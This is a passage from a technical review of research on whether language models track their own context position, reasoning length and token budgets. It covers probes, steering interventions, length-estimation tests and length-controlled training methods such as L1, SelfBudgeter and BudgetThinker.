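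A further test examined whether later hidden states contain anything new. It compared a probe that reads the current hidden state with a countdown that starts from the forecast at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token. The probe's error was lower by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the arithmetic problems, its error was 36.6 tokens, against 44.0 for the countdown. The estimate can also rise during a response. In another model, Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which usually comes just before the model rechecks its work, compared with a change of about −1 at matched positions. The model may be predicting a longer response, or the probe may only have learned to react to "Wait".

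### Fuel Gauge

The most elaborate predictor of this kind is Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Fuel Gauge*, who treat progress as a tank that starts full and runs empty. A small network of 82,000 parameters reads the last eight hidden states from one layer of the model, and learns to output the fraction of the reasoning that is left:

r = 1 − i/N

A second stage fits a straight line, starting at 1, to all the readings so far and extends it to zero. If the line has fallen to 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, it will reach zero at 5,000, so the forecast is 4,000 more tokens. Yang and colleagues trained the network on reasoning from only 200 questions, which covered general knowledge for text models and images for models that also process pictures. They then tested it on other tasks.

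The error measure is the total error divided by the total of the true values, so 0.27 means the length forecasts were off by about 27% overall.

| Error in forecast length | Science questions, Qwen3-8B | Visual mathematics, Qwen3VL-4B | Short videos, Qwen3VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length as the guess | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.71 |
| Same network, trained to output N directly | 0.58 | 0.50 | 4.78 |
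| Fuel Gauge | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The first-stage readings were more accurate than the forecasts, with an error of 0.13 on the science questions. The accuracy is enough to help with memory allocation, and on those questions Yang and colleagues cut the number of separate allocations per response from 533 to about 40. The estimate is still loose, since a 27% error on a 10,000-token chain of reasoning is 2,700 tokens.

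### Progress or position?

A hidden state that doesn't represent progress might still predict the fraction of reasoning completed. If most chains of reasoning are about 4,000 tokens long, a predictor that could read token position from the hidden state would do fairly well by dividing that position by 4,000.

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe on Qwen3-4B was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 21% on chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which they had kept out of the training data. For a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy fell from 31% to 13%, barely better than chance.

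On benchmark problems, the best DeepScaleR probe was off by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for a simple method that divides the token's position by the average length for that benchmark. For the longer chains the two were about equal, at 32.0 and 31.7. The comparison slightly favors the simple method, which was given the true average length of the chains under test. Even so, it suggests that much of what such probes detect is position combined with an expected length.

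The video results for Fuel Gauge are some evidence that it measures more than position divided by a typical length. Reasoning about short videos was much shorter than the reasoning in the training data, which is why the average-length guess failed so badly. A network that had learned only that ratio should have failed in the same way, treating a nearly finished chain as one that had barely begun. Fuel Gauge got worse, but its error stayed below 0.5. It probably detects something about the content or style of the reasoning, such as the difference between setting up a problem and checking an answer.

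Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to write a percentage at intervals in their reasoning to report their progress. The best of these models, a version of Qwen3-4B, was off by 16 percentage points on mathematics. To measure how much of this error was unavoidable, they restarted the original model eight times from the same partial solution. The differences in final length moved the true percentage by less than 3 points on average, so the model could in principle have done much better. The model learned to write these percentages from thousands of labelled examples, and it could base them on the visible text as easily as on an internal estimate. On tasks outside mathematics, estimates from position and typical length were often more accurate than the model's own.

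### Changing how long a model reasons

Interventions could in principle show that the model uses an internal estimate of progress, as they did for line breaking. Several groups have tried this and have changed how long a model reasons, but it is less clear that they did so by changing such an estimate.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) fitted a linear probe to predict the fraction of reasoning completed from the last layer's hidden states. During generation, they added a multiple of the probe's direction, θ, to every hidden state, which raised the predicted progress and shortened the reasoning. On competition mathematics with a cap of 512 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers rose from 36 to 100. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, they rose only from 278 to 284, and a smaller Llama-based model's fell from 112 to 102. The prompt didn't mention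 the cap. The intervention helped mainly because shorter reasoning more often finished before reaching it.

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the direction is an active control signal. But they intervened after all the attention layers, where the only remaining step is to turn the hidden state h into a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, that is multiplication by a matrix W:

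W(h + αθ) = Wh + αWθ

Because the extra term is the same at every step, the intervention gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. If words typical of late reasoning, such as "therefore", get a bonus and words such as "wait" get a penalty, the reasoning will be shorter whether or not the model keeps an estimate of progress.

Interventions in earlier layers avoid this objection. Sheng and colleagues took the average difference between hidden states for hard and easy problems and added it in various amounts. This lengthened or shortened the reasoning without affecting the length of the final answer, and it worked partly by changing the score of the marker that closes the reasoning. Merzouk and colleagues could also lengthen or shorten answers by adding their probe's direction at one layer. Yang and colleagues adjusted the hidden states to raise or lower Fuel Gauge's reading,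 and length changed almost linearly with it. They argue that changing the reading would not have affected length if the two were only coincidentally correlated. This does show that the reading is connected to something that affects length, but that could be the model's estimate of the problem's difficulty or its tendency to double-check, neither of which measures how much is left.

The closest parallel to line breaking comes from Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*. They found that activations in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models trace a curve that makes one turn over a complete chain of reasoning. The shape alone is weak evidence, because gradual drift in high-dimensional data often looks like such a curve when projected onto a few dimensions, but their interventions are more informative. Switching off the attention heads most responsible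 for the curve made the models write for longer, and moving the activations along it faster or slower changed the length of the output. But replacing the natural curve with an artificial one that moved at constant speed made the reasoning collapse, which suggests that the same directions also carry the content of the calculation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, erasing the line count did little harm to anything except line breaks.

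The length of the reasoning also depends on chance differences in wording. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that replacing the first token of the reasoning with one that usually begins longer chains makes the rest of the reasoning longer, even when all the other tokens so far are the same. A model's forecast at the end of the prompt therefore can't fully determine where it will stop.

### Do models know when to stop?

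Whether a model recognises a good place to stop is a separate question from whether its stopping point can be predicted. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, conclude that models do recognise a good place to stop, although ordinary generation hides this. In one example, a model reached the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452 before it stopped. In all three models examined, more than half of the correct solutions contained steps after the answer first appeared.

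Their evidence comes from output probabilities, not hidden states. They kept several candidate chains of reasoning at once, extended each with its most probable next tokens, and retained those with the highest average log-probability over the whole chain. On 100 mathematics problems, ordinary sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model gave 84% accuracy with an average of 3,126 tokens of reasoning, while the search with four candidates gave 92% with 2,213 tokens. When the closing marker appeared among the possible next tokens of these chains, it tended to rank first. Choosing candidates by the probability of the latest token alone, and stopping as soon as the marker appeared, shortened the reasoning to 1,712 tokens but reduced accuracy to 79%.

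The model therefore assigns high probability to short, correct chains and to stopping at the end of one. This can reasonably be called "knowing when to stop", but only in a weak sense. Direct solutions may simply contain fewer improbable steps, and an outside procedure has to find them. Without that procedure, the same model often keeps generating.

Some runs reach the token limit before the model finishes reasoning. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5% of the problems and answered 96.5% of those correctly. On the other 43.5%, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit, and its accuracy was 11.5%.

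They then ran the problems again and trained probes to predict from the first 50 to 300 tokens whether a run would finish. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random finished run above a random unfinished one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored between 0.56 and 0.62, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for a baseline that used only visible signs, such as repetition and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The probes did better at eight of nine points, but their average advantage of 0.035 was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

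Even this may overstate the result. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value, which makes a useless probe look slightly useful. They also had no baseline for problem difficulty, which matters because each exam runs from easy to hard. In the first run, 41 of the 87 unfinished attempts were on the last five problems of an exam, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. A predictor that used only whether a problem was among the last five would have an AUC of about 0.66, better than any of the probes.

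The outcome may also be predictable only up to a point. The second run used the same settings, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, but 62% of the attempts finished instead of 56.5%. Small numerical differences presumably changed the outcome for at least 11 of the 200 problems.

### A natural end and an imposed limit

The 10,000-token ceiling in that experiment was a setting in the experimenters' software, and the model could not detect it. Suppose a run would naturally have finished after 12,000 tokens. It would count as a failure to converge under the 10,000-token ceiling but as a success under a 20,000-token one, even though the hidden states over the first 10,000 tokens would be the same. A probe can therefore at best estimate the run's natural length, and someone who knows the ceiling has to compare the two.

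Other experiments excluded outputs cut off by a length limit, so their predictors learned nothing about being cut off. Merzouk and colleagues discarded every answer that reached their maximum length, because its true number of remaining tokens was unknown. Eisenstadt and colleagues trained their probe only on reasoning that had ended successfully. A reading of "90% complete" therefore means that the model is about to finish, however full its context window is.

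Training can blur the distinction somewhat. If developers train a model under a fixed cap and give no credit for unfinished answers, the model may learn to finish within that cap. Its natural stopping points would then reflect the training cap out of habit, and would not change when an operator set a different one.

A forecast of the natural length would be most useful to a model that also had a figure for its remaining context. If the model predicted that it would need 8,000 more tokens and the text stated that 5,000 were left, it could shorten its plan. It would have to compare an internal estimate with a number in the text, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the length of the next word with the space left on the line. The experiments on reasoning length didn't test this, because they didn't give the model that number.

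## Asking models how long their context is

The simplest test of whether a model can report its position is to ask it how many tokens its context contains and compare the answer with the true count. Few researchers have published such a test, but the results so far suggest that models are bad at estimating the length of long contexts unless the text includes a count. In related studies, researchers ask models how much they have written or how long they have been working.

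A model that misstates the length of its context may still register roughly how much text there is, but not know how to express that in tokens. The average error is not enough to tell this apart from having no sense of length, but the pattern of wrong answers sometimes is.

### Fifty prompts and three models

Shao, Shen and colleagues report the most direct test in an appendix to *Context Language Models* (September 2026). They gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the same 50 inputs of varying length and asked each model to estimate the number of tokens in its current context. Each model also made estimates with a token count inserted as a hint 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the text.

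GPT-5.4's estimates were the closest to the true counts, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's tended to be too low. On longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave the same few answers, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues conclude that existing models have limited awareness of length in long contexts.

The repeated answers are more informative than the size of the errors. If a model were reading a noisy internal count, inputs of 30,000 and 60,000 tokens would usually get different answers, and the errors would scatter around the true values. If both inputs get the answer 9,800, the answer isn't changing with the length. The number 9,800 also looks like the result of an actual count, whereas someone with only a rough idea would probably say 10,000. A model could have learned from its training data what token counts usually look like and produced a plausible one. Shao and colleagues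 similarly conjecture that the repeated values reflect examples of token counting from training.

A coarse internal signal could still partly determine the answers, since a model might detect only that the input is long and then give a stock figure. But 9,800 and 10,400 are only about 6% apart, which would be a strange spacing for a coarse scale. The hidden states may also contain more accurate information about length than the answers do.

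Stock answers would also produce underestimates. If a model answered 9,800 for every input above that length, it would fall further short as the inputs got longer, which might explain Claude 4.6 Sonnet's low estimates. An agent that knew the limit but underestimated t would think it had more room than it did. Rushing comes from the opposite mistake, so underestimating t can't explain it unless the model also assumes a limit that is far too low.

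GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet are no longer their developers' newest models, and no published test of this kind appears to cover their successors.

### Why a later hint helps

Hints improved the estimates, and hints nearer the end of the input improved them more. This is useful when building an agent, but it is not evidence that a model detects its position.

Suppose the input consists of ten reports of similar length, 80,000 tokens in all, and a note after the fifth report gives the count so far as 40,000. Five reports come before the note and five after it, so the model doubles the number and answers 80,000, as a person with a printout could.

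When the halfway point is less obvious, the model has to add its own estimate of the text after the hint:

estimated total = hint + estimated length of the text after the hint

If the model instead always underestimated the length of unlabelled text by half, it would make the following errors on the same 80,000-token input.

| Position of hint | Tokens stated | Tokens left to estimate | Estimated total | Error |
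|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 25% | 20,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| 75% | 60,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |

The error falls by three quarters even though the model is no better at judging length. A hint could also help by showing the model how many tokens a given amount of text contains. The error would then fall faster than in the table, because the model would also estimate the remaining text more accurately.

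### Transcripts of agents at work

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on real agent transcripts. They took 29 runs in which an agent had decided to move part of its context into an archive, and used each transcript as it stood at the first such decision. They removed everything that could reveal a size, including notices with token counts. They then searched the transcripts and found no remaining usage figures. They also shortened the longest transcripts to 100,000 tokens to fit every model's context window.

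The models had to estimate the length of the whole transcript and of four blocks within it. Their estimates were poorly calibrated without a display of token usage. Giving them a ledger of the true figures corrected this, which is unsurprising because the ledger contains the answers.

A model with an accurate internal count at the end of the transcript could report the total length directly. To size a block in the middle, it would need the counts at the block's start and end, and would have to subtract one from the other. Failure to size blocks is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a sense of position than failure to report the total.

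### Estimating what the model has written

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge the length of their own output. They collected 1,000 summaries of government reports from three small open models, with target lengths of 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length in tokens. Although the model produced every token of the summary, it reads it as it would read anyone's text, so the test measures how well the model judges the length of a document.

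The average error grew with the length of the summary. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models lose track of longer texts, but the growth alone doesn't show that. A model that was always 20% off would miss by 20 tokens on a 100-token summary and by 80 on a 400-token one.

Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating length in words than in tokens, and the same was true when it had to write to a given length. On the government reports, it missed token targets by an average of 109 tokens and word targets by an average of 33 words. Qwen3-8B didn't show this pattern in its writing, with average misses of 52 tokens and 61 words.

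Xiao and colleagues also gave the models an external counter, which inserted the number of tokens used so far at the end of each sentence. Most of the models could use this count, although they couldn't reliably produce it themselves. Qwen3-8B's average miss on token targets fell from 52 to 23, and Llama's fell from 109 to 34. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, got slightly worse on token targets, going from 58 to 61, but the counter did help it with word and sentence targets.

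Training a model to count words doesn't necessarily make it better at controlling the length of its responses. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to count the words in their own earlier responses, then tested whether they kept to requested lengths. On a 100-point measure, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7. The counting practice helped only after a second stage of training that rewarded responses of the right length, when models that had practised counting scored 3.93 points higher on average than models that had not.

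Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe on the last token of a response from Qwen2.5-7B could predict the response's length as early as the second layer. This is roughly as expected, since even untrained causal transformers carry some position information.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) instead had coding agents predict how many tokens a task would take before they started. Every model tended to predict too few, and the predictions were only modestly correlated with actual use. A model with a perfect count of its context could make the same mistake, because the number of tokens depends on how the work goes. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates made after work on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle were also biased. They were about 24% too high when the model had expressed worry about its token limit and 19% too low when it had not.

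### Elapsed time

If a model writes at a steady speed, the number of tokens it has written roughly indicates how much time has passed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models use tokens as units of time in this way. They call this the Token-Time Hypothesis and tested it in three experiments on open models.

In the first experiment, a model saw 300 pairs of chatbot responses and had to decide which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. Both responses answered the same prompt but differed substantially in length. In the basic version, the instructions stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer response was the right answer. Other versions added token counts or timestamps. In some, the timestamps contradicted the lengths, and the right answer was the response with the longer generation time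 according to the timestamps.

| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.8% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| With token counts | 92.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Timestamps that contradict length | 26.8% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| The same, with token counts added | 12.9% | 40.1% | 99.1% |

The models associate longer text with more writing time. Smaller models rely on this so heavily that they ignore a timestamp that contradicts it, and they do so more often when they are given a token count. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, almost always followed the timestamps. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can perceive the passage of time, but the models were comparing two finished texts. Nothing in the task depended on how long the models had been running or how much context they had used.

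The second experiment added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions. Answers were on average 10.6% shorter for common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter for school mathematics and 5.5% shorter for hard science questions, with little loss of accuracy. A model could do this without any sense of time, since a request for a quick answer usually means a short one. Wang and colleagues discuss this possible link between urgency and short answers.

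The third experiment is closer to the situation of an agent that has to ration its tokens. The model moved through an eight-by-eight grid to find a hidden bomb before it went off, and the more reasoning the model wrote, the more time it used up. At one setting, 500 tokens used up five seconds. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran out. Qwen-2.5-72B, which was terse throughout, barely changed. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut its reasoning sharply after the first step, but it did so even without a time limit. At every step, the model received the remaining time in seconds, so the models that adapted could have been responding to the displayed number, as an agent might respond to a token-budget signal.

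A more direct test of elapsed time gave worse results. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Their estimates correlated with the actual durations at 0.55 and 0.35 respectively, while two small open models showed no significant correlation. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In a test of longer agent tasks, it answered "30 seconds" for work that had run for ten minutes.

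Garikaparthi also built 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 pairs, which Garikaparthi attributes to reliance on apparent difficulty. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Guessing would produce a score that low 3.3% of the time, and GPT-5 was one of four models tested; the other three scored between 45% and 55%. The differences in time were also small. In one pair, the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

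These failures are weak evidence about models' awareness of context position, because elapsed time depends on facts outside the text. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 20 on a home computer and 8 through an online service. In this respect, elapsed time is more like the context limit C than the token count t. A model that knew exactly how many tokens it had written would still need outside information about its speed.

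### Tokenizers and tools

Asking a model for a token count is awkward. Unlike a person reading a word, a model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, say this is why models do poorly on tasks such as counting the parts of a character. Their benchmark also tests what they call token awareness, but its tokens are mostly words or characters, so a high score on that test wouldn't show that a model can count the tokens its own tokenizer produces.

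Tokens may be no easier for a model to count than letters, even though it processes tokens one by one. It has no list of tokens with the boundaries marked, and the text it learned from describes length mostly in words and pages. When that text gives token counts, they may come from another company's tokenizer.

Tokenizers differ enough to matter when researchers build tests. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long contexts, gives the same prompts to Gemini, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.6 models. It counts each prompt's tokens with three tokenizers and fills the prompt until the largest count approaches the target, so the prompt falls further short of the target under the other two. Its counts also include tokens that the chat format adds around the messages, which a model might leave out of its estimate. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* notes that translating a text into another language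 can also change its token count drastically.

A wrong conversion rate would make a model's estimates too high or too low by a fairly constant percentage, so it can't explain the repeated figures for texts of different lengths in the test by Shao and colleagues. Experimenters could reduce the problem by also asking for the length in words, or by checking whether a model's estimates rank the prompts correctly by length.

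Tools create the opposite problem, because they can make a model look more aware than it is. A model that can run code could pass its text through a tokenizer, or count the characters and divide by four. The main system in *Context Language Models* copies the model's context into a file that the model can edit with shell commands, so a character count would take a single command. Without tools, a model that reasons at length before it answers could still count paragraphs and multiply. Any of these methods may be good enough for an agent tracking how full its window is, but a correct answer from one of them is not evidence of an internal count.

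## Keeping to a limit on thinking tokens

A thinking budget is a limit or target for the number of tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Users set one to save money or time, since a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens about a single hard problem. Budgets can also test whether a model tracks the length of its own reasoning. The context limit C is usually absent from the text, but a user can state a thinking budget B in the prompt. After i tokens of reasoning, the model has B − i left, so it only needs to keep count of i.

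However, a model can finish near its budget without counting tokens. Given a budget of 1,000 tokens, it could adopt a style of writing that usually takes about that many and never check its progress. It is tracking only if it keeps a running estimate of i and adjusts what it writes next accordingly. The software around the model can also do the counting, either by inserting reminders into the reasoning or by ending the reasoning at the limit.

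### Stating the budget in the prompt

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave DeepSeek-R1 competition mathematics problems with budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The prompt told the model to keep track of its budget and finish within 100 tokens of it. R1 reasoned for about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens made the reasoning about 20% longer on average, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5%. Accuracy didn't depend on the budget either, and two other wordings of the prompt produced the same pattern.

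R1 may not have tried to count its tokens, since its reasoning mentioned the budget in only one response. Marjanović and colleagues point out that R1's training rewarded correct answers in the right format, regardless of budget. A model could estimate its length well and still not use that estimate to keep to a budget.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models responded a little more to the requested budget. On school arithmetic problems, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for 256 tokens of reasoning and got 433, then asked for 1,024 and got 735. Quadrupling the budget made the reasoning only 70% longer. The length stayed close to what the problems seemed to need, and accuracy was the same at every budget.

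An older example shows how a stated budget can shorten an answer without any counting. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o-mini a word problem that required it to add up the hours of five activities. It reached the right answer under all three of these instructions:

| Instruction | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | 258 |
| Think step by step and use less than 50 tokens | 86 |
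| Think step by step and use less than 10 tokens | 157 |

The 50-token budget removed two thirds of the answer, much of which had been repetition, such as a separate total for each day. But "use less than 50 tokens" is also a request for brevity, so a model could shorten its answer while ignoring the number. The answer was still 72% over the limit. When the limit was lowered to 10 tokens, the answer got longer. Han and colleagues call this token elasticity, and suggest that the model stops following a limit it can't meet and goes back to reasoning at length. That may be right, but a model that was monitoring its length could still have kept the overrun small.

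Asking for brevity without giving a number is one way to separate the two effects. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) included this among several ways of controlling a 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked problems. They found that telling the model to think for longer could make it do so. Wang and colleagues' "big hurry" prompts also changed the length without giving a number.

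Stating a numerical limit in the prompt worked less well. Muennighoff and colleagues tested five token limits, and the model kept within only two of them. They concluded that it could not reliably count tokens even when trained to do so. They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, with each step meant to be about 100 tokens. The model wrote a few long steps when the limit was low and many short ones when it was high, so the total length hardly changed. A model can count steps much as a reader would because, unlike tokens, they are visible units of text.

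Newer open models have the same weakness. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) report in *Budget Internalization* that models not trained on stated budgets largely ignore them. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that instructions to stay within a budget did not reliably keep models to a limit when they wrote code.

### Rewarding the right length

If models ignore budgets because training never rewarded them for doing otherwise, the obvious remedy is to add a reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added "Think for n tokens" to each mathematics problem, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and scored each response as follows:

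reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − actual length|

The training method, GRPO, generates several attempts at the same problem. It makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely in future and the others less likely. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and the model makes four attempts:

| Length | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 1.00 |
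| 1,400 | Yes | 0.88 |
| 3,000 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | No | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.57, so training favours the two correct attempts near the target and discourages both the wrong answer and the correct answer that ran 2,000 tokens over. A correct answer scores below a wrong answer of exactly the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

The resulting model, L1-Exact, followed the requested lengths much more closely than the models above. Aggarwal and Welleck give its error on mathematics as about 3%, but they compare the target with the average length of all the responses, so responses that are too long and too short cancel out. If half the responses to a 1,000-token request had 800 tokens and half had 1,200, the error by this measure would be zero. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%. A further 500 training steps reduced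 it to 10%.

| Type of question | Error of the average length | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

A model that relied on a token count should be about equally accurate in all three rows, because a thousand tokens is the same amount of text whatever the subject. L1-Exact's accuracy differed between them. It had trained only on mathematics, and may instead have learned how to write a mathematical solution of roughly the right size. The evidence is not conclusive, because the errors on general knowledge were largest at high budgets, where the model may have had nothing left to add. It could have detected that it was short of the target and stopped anyway.

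L1-Exact seems to use a larger budget mainly for checking. Words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. In one example with a 512-token budget, the model incorrectly added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and gave a wrong answer. With a budget of 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right, checked it, and solved the problem. A model can lengthen or shorten a response by adding or dropping checks, without tracking how many tokens it has used.

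Even so, an error as low as 10% on mathematics is hard to explain by style alone, because the same style produces a longer solution to a hard problem than to an easy one. To land near 1,000 tokens on both, the model has to allow for the difference in advance or track its length and notice when it is running long or short. A token's position in the context may well give the model the information it needs for tracking, because the prompts were short and position was therefore close to the number of reasoning tokens so far. No published experiment appears to test whether L1 uses this information. One could put 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the question and see whether the reasoning got shorter.

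The details of the reward affect how much a good result would show. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a variant, L1-Max, which treats the number as an upper limit. For a correct answer, its reward is

0.5 + 0.0003 × (n − actual length)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 400 tokens scores 0.68 and one of 1,000 scores 0.50. Shorter is better, so a model can do well by being brief whatever the number is. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model trained with both rewards, but with only five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A model could handle five budgets by learning five styles, whereas L1 had to deal with any number in its range.

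Marjanović and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The model wrote very short responses when it was rewarded for staying under the token budget. When they instead rewarded it for finishing within 100 tokens of the budget, the length of its responses followed the budget, but it solved fewer puzzles than a model trained without a length reward.

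In one response, this second model wrote that it had managed "to think through the solution while staying within 300 tokens". Marjanović and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that it had become more aware of its token use. But the remark contains no count, and a model could learn to write it at the end of every response. It would be evidence of awareness only if it were absent or different when the response ran over the limit. Earlier in the same response, the model miscalculated 73 − 91 as −8 and so rejected a correct solution, which is a reason to doubt its arithmetic about tokens as well.

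### Brevity learned from a hidden cap

A model can also learn to reason within a limit that never appears in its prompts. Developers usually train reasoning models with a cap on the length of each attempt, to save computing time, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer earns nothing. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics in this way, then gave them far more room: up to 64,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B and 16,000 for the others. These were the average lengths of their responses to competition problems:

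| Model | Before training | After training with the lower cap | After training with the higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (caps of 4,000 and 8,000) | 27,320 | 4,970 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B (caps of 1,000 and 2,000) | 6,850 | 1,050 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (caps of 1,000 and 2,000) | 6,110 | 1,010 | 1,970 |

The models had learned to write shorter solutions, not to stop at a particular token count. Several of these averages are close to the training cap, but an average near the cap means that many responses went past it, to lengths that training would have cut off. The models also kept their solutions short when they had room for longer ones. At 4,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with that cap scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original model. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points lower because it could not use the extra room as the original did.

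Zavidnyi and colleagues also checked whether the trained model was just stopping too soon. They removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its accuracy on the competition problems at 64,000 tokens didn't improve. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself. This compression seems to result from the zero reward for unfinished attempts. When the software instead forced an answer from each unfinished attempt during training, most of the effect disappeared, along with most of the benefit at short lengths.

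This confirms that a model's natural stopping points can reflect a training cap. An agent that seems to hurry could therefore be cutting its work short because of a habit learned in training, without estimating how much room it has left.

### A budget the model sets itself

A model can set its own token budget instead of being given one. Han and colleagues had the model estimate a budget for each question and then put the estimate in the prompt, which reduced token use by 67% and accuracy by less than 3%. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a token budget first and then a solution of about that length.

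The training has two stages:

1. The model learns the format from existing solutions, each labelled with its true length.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and solutions close to the announced length. It also penalises the model for announcing more tokens than the original model had needed for a correct answer.

In one version, 96% of the solutions were within 50% of the announced budget and 65% were within 20%. The model may have made its solution fit the budget, or it may have predicted the solution's length and then written as usual. Hidden states before the reasoning starts do contain information about its eventual length, which is consistent with the second explanation.

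Li and colleagues separated these possibilities when they filled in the number themselves, with budgets from 50 to 2,000 tokens. The average length rose along a straight line:

average length = a + s × budget

If a model counted up to its budget, the intercept a would be 0 and the slope s would be 1. When users set the budget, the slope was only moderate, and a was larger for harder problems. When the model set its own budgets on a set of mathematics problems, the slope was 1.025. This close match seems to be due in good part to the model predicting how many tokens it would need. A user's number still affects the length but doesn't act as a strict limit, so Li and colleagues suggest using the line to calculate which number will produce the desired length.

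They also compared pairs of correct solutions in which their model's was less than 70% as long as the original model's. In 96% of these pairs, their model's solution was shorter because it dropped filler such as "Hmm, okay" and "Let me check". In the other 4%, it used a more efficient method.

### Reminders during the reasoning

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, argue that a model needs reminders of its budget as it goes, not just a number at the start. Their software divides the budget into eighths and inserts a special token at each division to show what fraction is left. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a reminder appears every 500 tokens. The same eight reminders work for any budget, so the model sees the same "half left" token after 1,000 tokens of 2,000 as after 5,000 of 10,000.

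They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned from 41,000 worked solutions with the reminders already in place. The budget in each example was the solution's true length, rounded up to the next multiple of 50. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, the right format and a suitable length, with the length part equal to

1 − γ × ((budget − actual length) / budget)²

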